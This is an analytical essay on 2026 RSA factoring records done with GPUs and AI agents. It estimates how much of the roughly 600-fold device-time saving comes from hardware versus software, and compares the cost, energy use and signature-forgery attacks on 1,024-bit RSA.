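In both cases the agents did engineering on a known method. They may have helped a great deal, because moving a large program to a different kind of chip is slow work and few people know both the sieve and GPUs well. Measuring how much they helped would require a team of programmers to do the same job without agents.

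The published totals also leave out the computing used to run the agents. Lu's figure of about 4,900 GPU-days is the sum of three stages of the sieve, so it excludes failed tests too. That is reasonable for estimating how much computing the next factorisation will need, since the software now exists, but a full total for this one would include the agents and the failed tests.

### 600 core-years per GPU-year

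Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take "roughly three times" as much computation as RSA-250. The NFS formula gives a ratio of 2.6. Thomé's figure is probably better, because the actual computing time also rose somewhat faster than the formula predicts between RSA-240 and RSA-250. Tripling RSA-250's 2,700 core-years gives a baseline of 8,100 core-years on the Xeon processors of 2020. Lu needed 13.5 GPU-years, so each GPU-year replaced 600 core-years.

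The 2,700 core-years don't include polynomial selection, though, and Lu's 13.5 GPU-years do. A comparison by stage avoids the mismatch, if each stage would have grown threefold:

| Stage | RSA-250, core-years | Baseline for RSA-260, core-years | Lu's computation, GPU-days | Core-years per GPU-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | Not included | | 643 | |
| Sieving | 2,450 | 7,350 | 3,813 | 700 |
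| Linear algebra | 250 | 750 | 467 | 590 |
| Last two together | 2,700 | 8,100 | 4,280 | 690 |

Using the formula's ratio of 2.6 and including polynomial selection gives a figure of about 515. The 600 could therefore reasonably be anything from 500 to 700, which is a narrow range for an extrapolated baseline. It is harder to say what the number measures.

The 600 is neither a hardware factor nor an algorithmic one, because no program ran on both machines and no machine ran both programs:

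| | Xeon core | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| CADO-NFS of 2020 | 8,100 core-years (extrapolated) | Cannot use the GPU |
| Lu's GPU version | GPU code cannot run | 13.5 GPU-years |

The identity in the first section can split a speedup into hardware and algorithmic factors only if we have a time for the old program on the new hardware or the new program on the old hardware. We have neither. Attributing the whole factor of 600 to hardware would ignore the work of writing a program for the chip, while attributing it all to algorithms would credit Lu and the agents with the chip's contribution. Averaging over the two orders of upgrade doesn't help, since each order requires one of the missing times.

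The number also looks bigger because it compares a whole GPU chip, with thousands of arithmetic units, to a single processor core. The Xeon Gold 6130 has 16 cores, so one GPU did the work of about 38 of these processors.

Because the matrix sizes are known, one part of the saving can be estimated separately. The work in the linear algebra grows roughly with the number of rows times the number of nonzero entries. For RSA-250 the team had 405 million rows and about 102 billion nonzero entries. For RSA-260, Kjfriedo gives 656 million rows and 98.4 billion entries. By this measure the work grew by a factor of only 1.56, instead of 3. The easier matrix therefore explains a factor of 1.9 of the saving in the last stage, and the GPU and its code explain the remaining factor of about 305.

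That 1.9 could come from better settings, or from extra sieving, which earlier teams used to make their matrices easier. Lu collected 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct. If Lu sieved longer than necessary to make the matrix easier, the extra sieving accounts for some of the 1.9, and the 700 for the sieving stage understates what the new program could do.

### Measurements that would separate chip and software

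Three fairly small tests would help a lot in separating the algorithmic gains from the hardware gains. The first is to run the 2020 version of CADO-NFS on a 2026 CPU, which would show how much the old program gains from six years of better cores. The second is to run Lu's program on a GPU from around 2020. The third is to add any new settings and tricks that don't depend on the GPU to the CPU version, and time it on the old Xeon.

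Timing a small random sample of the sieving on each machine is enough for this, so nobody has to repeat a factorisation. The comparison with the 2016 record used the same method.

Suppose, with invented results, that a new core runs the old program twice as fast as an old core, that a GPU from 2020 runs Lu's program at a quarter of the speed, and that the portable tricks make the old Xeon 1.5 times faster. The 600 then breaks up as follows:

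- A factor of 4 is the improvement in GPUs since 2020, which is a proper hardware factor.
- A factor of 1.5 is a proper algorithmic factor, measured on the old machine.
- The remaining factor of 100 is what a 2020 GPU with GPU code gains over a 2020 core with ordinary code.

The last factor can't be split further, but it would mean that anyone who wrote the program could have had a hundredfold saving per device since 2020. The factor of 2 for new cores is separate from the 600. It means that someone who bought new ordinary processors in 2026 would need only 300 of their cores to match one GPU.

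### Price and energy

Because a GPU and a core are such different things to own, it makes more sense to compare them by cost. Lu estimated the value of the computing at $414,000, or about $3.50 per GPU-hour. The baseline of 8,100 core-years is 71 million core-hours, and what those would have cost depends on the price of a core:

| Assumed price per core-hour | Cost of the baseline | Saving with GPUs |
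|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | $355,000 | 0.9 |
| 1 cent | $710,000 | 1.7 |
| 2 cents | $1.4 million | 3.4 |
| 5 cents | $3.6 million | 8.6 |

The factor of 600 in device time therefore becomes a factor of between 1 and 10 in cost. According to kjfriedo, Lu put the reduction in the practical cost of sieving at about tenfold over the previous public state of the art. On the baseline used here, a tenfold reduction corresponds to a price of 5 cents per core-hour. A university with its own machines might pay much less per core-hour, and its gain would then be smaller.

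The table is also based on the cores used for the RSA-250 record. If a 2026 core is twice as fast and rents for the same 2 cents, the saving drops from a factor of 3.4 to 1.7. Measuring the old program's speed on a new processor would remove the part of the GPUs' apparent advantage that comes only from comparing them with older cores.

The cost of the factorisation depends on whether the GPUs would otherwise have been idle. Readers on Hacker News quoted Lu's statement that it "ran at no marginal cost on spare or fragmented compute". One of them, who had worked on volunteer computing projects for two decades, objected that this is false of modern chips. It was nearly true in the 1990s, when machines drew about the same power whether they were busy or not. A busy GPU uses far more electricity than an idle one, and the data centre has to remove the heat. The objection is right, but the added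 electricity cost is modest. If each GPU and its share of the cooling draw an extra kilowatt, 4,900 GPU-days use about 118,000 kilowatt-hours, or $12,000 at 10 cents each. The factorisation would therefore cost about $12,000 for a company with idle GPUs and about $400,000 for anyone who had to rent them.

An energy comparison does not depend on who owns the machines. If a Xeon core draws 10 watts, including its share of the server's power, the baseline would have used 710,000 kilowatt-hours, six times as much as the GPUs. Real measurements could easily change that ratio by a factor of two, but they would hardly bring it near 600.

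### From RSA-260 to RSA-896

Both September records were set on GPUs, so the RSA-260 run can serve as a baseline for RSA-896. The formula gives RSA-896 as about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-260, which predicts 35 GPU-years. Weis used about 30, a saving of a factor of 1.2. If RSA-896 were 3 times as hard, the saving would be a factor of 1.35.

Neither figure is evidence that Weis and Claude had the better program. GPUs of different generations differ in speed by more than that, the 30 is a round number, and the two totals may not include the same stages. Still, two projects at different companies got very similar results, which suggests that the saving doesn't depend on one unusually clever program.

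*Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896. That is 900 GPU-years, or $28 million at Lu's price. If the work keeps growing as fast as it did between RSA-240 and RSA-250, the ratio is about 46 and the cost is $42 million. A large technology company or a government could afford either amount. The website notes that its ratios leave out memory bandwidth and the difficulties of the linear algebra, which are likely to be worse at that size.

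For 2,048-bit keys, the minimum size in current recommendations, the estimates diverge. Cook estimates that such a key is roughly 10¹⁰ times as hard to factor as RSA-260, while the website's ratios imply about 9 × 10¹⁰. The two estimates differ by a factor of about nine for the same jump in key size, though this has no practical importance because factoring the key is infeasible either way.

### Earlier moves to GPUs

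GPUs had helped with the sieve before. For each special-q, the qualifying pairs (a, b) form a lattice, or regular grid, and *lattice sieving* marks the points that each small prime divides. The marks for one prime lie far apart in memory, so this step depends heavily on memory access. The program then divides the small primes out of the promising candidates and tries to split what is left into a few large primes. This second step, *cofactorisation*, is mostly arithmetic on many separate numbers, which suits a GPU much better.

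*Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* describes a program that moved only the second step, cofactorisation, to the GPU. One GTX 580, a graphics card from 2010, could do the cofactorisation for several quad-core processors while they continued sieving. This produced more relations in less time, but the possible speedup was limited. If cofactorisation takes a third of the time, even an infinitely fast GPU makes the whole stage only 1.5 times faster. Lu moved the lattice sieving itself to GPUs, as well as the linear algebra, which removed that limit.

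The earlier program's speedup is also easier to attribute. The processors ran the same sieve with and without the graphics card, so an experimenter could time both setups and report how much the card and its code added. This comparison doesn't separate the card's contribution from the code's, but it keeps the rest of the system fixed.

A simpler algorithm can run entirely on GPUs. *cuda-mpqs*, by Heinrichs and Januszewski, describes a program that does this with the quadratic sieve, the predecessor of NFS. The program is among the fastest for numbers of around 100 digits, and in July 2026 it factored RSA-155, which was first factored with NFS in 1999. The quadratic sieve's running time grows faster with the size of the number than that of NFS. By the usual formulas, with their unknown terms dropped, RSA-155 is about 33,000 times as hard as RSA-100 for the quadratic sieve but only 2,900 times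 as hard for NFS. Between RSA-155 and RSA-260, the quadratic sieve would fall behind by a further factor of about 100. A speedup measured on 100-digit numbers would therefore have been a poor guide to which program to run on GPUs for a record.

### Forging a signature is a different problem

In September 2026 researchers also demonstrated an attack on 1,024-bit RSA that used 1,380 core-years and did not involve factoring any number. By the formula, factoring a 1,024-bit key with the software of 2020 would take about 540,000 core-years. Treating the attack as a factorization would therefore wrongly suggest a speedup of about 390 times, or that 1,024-bit keys had become as easy to factor as 808-bit ones.

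The attack forges RSA signatures without recovering the secret key. A key holder signs a message by applying the secret key to it, and the attacker needs temporary access to that operation. The attacker obtains signatures on many chosen numbers and later combines these signatures into a valid one on something the key holder never signed. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* points out that the method dates from 2007 and only the implementation is new. The attack works only on signatures without the usual formatting or padding.

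A point on the factoring curve is the computation needed to find a public number's factors from that number alone. A forger can also use the signing operation, and ends with a forged signature rather than the factors. Core-years don't measure this access. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026), a news report on later work, mentions four billion signing requests for one forgery. A device that signs 1,000 times a second would need 46 days to answer them. That is about an eighth of a core-year, which would be negligible in a total of 1,380, but an attacker who can reach the device for only a week can't carry out the attack with any number of core-years.

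The later work came from Google DeepMind in November. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers reduced the computation needed to forge 1,024-bit signatures and found a more efficient way to factor keys. Antipov gives a 3.5-fold cut in computation. If that is relative to the September forgery, the new attack takes about 400 core-years. The two attacks are comparable if they use the same number of signing requests, since both forge a signature on a key of the same size. If the new attack needs more requests, part of the saving is work moved from the attacker to the victim.

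DeepMind's other result is about factoring many keys together, and it needs care for another reason. Some of the work in such an attack serves all the keys at once. If the shared work costs S, the work for each key costs P and there are k keys, the average cost per key is

$$\frac{S}{k}+P$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking one key separately takes 1,000 units of work, and that a joint attack takes S = 15,000 units of shared work plus P = 50 for each key. For 100 keys, the joint attack averages 200 units per key, a fivefold saving. For a single key it takes 15,050 units, about fifteen times as much as the ordinary method. Only an attacker who wants at least 16 keys and can do all the shared work saves anything. Plotting the average of 200 units on the factoring curve would suggest a fivefold algorithmic gain for every attacker, even though one who wants a single bank's key gains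 nothing.

The curve also includes only published work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that in December the US National Security Agency advised an immediate move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, after OpenAI and Anthropic made findings they have not released. Mowshowitz adds that, as far as outsiders know, it would be wrong to call current encryption "cracked". Such findings can't be compared with any baseline unless the problem and the computation required are published.
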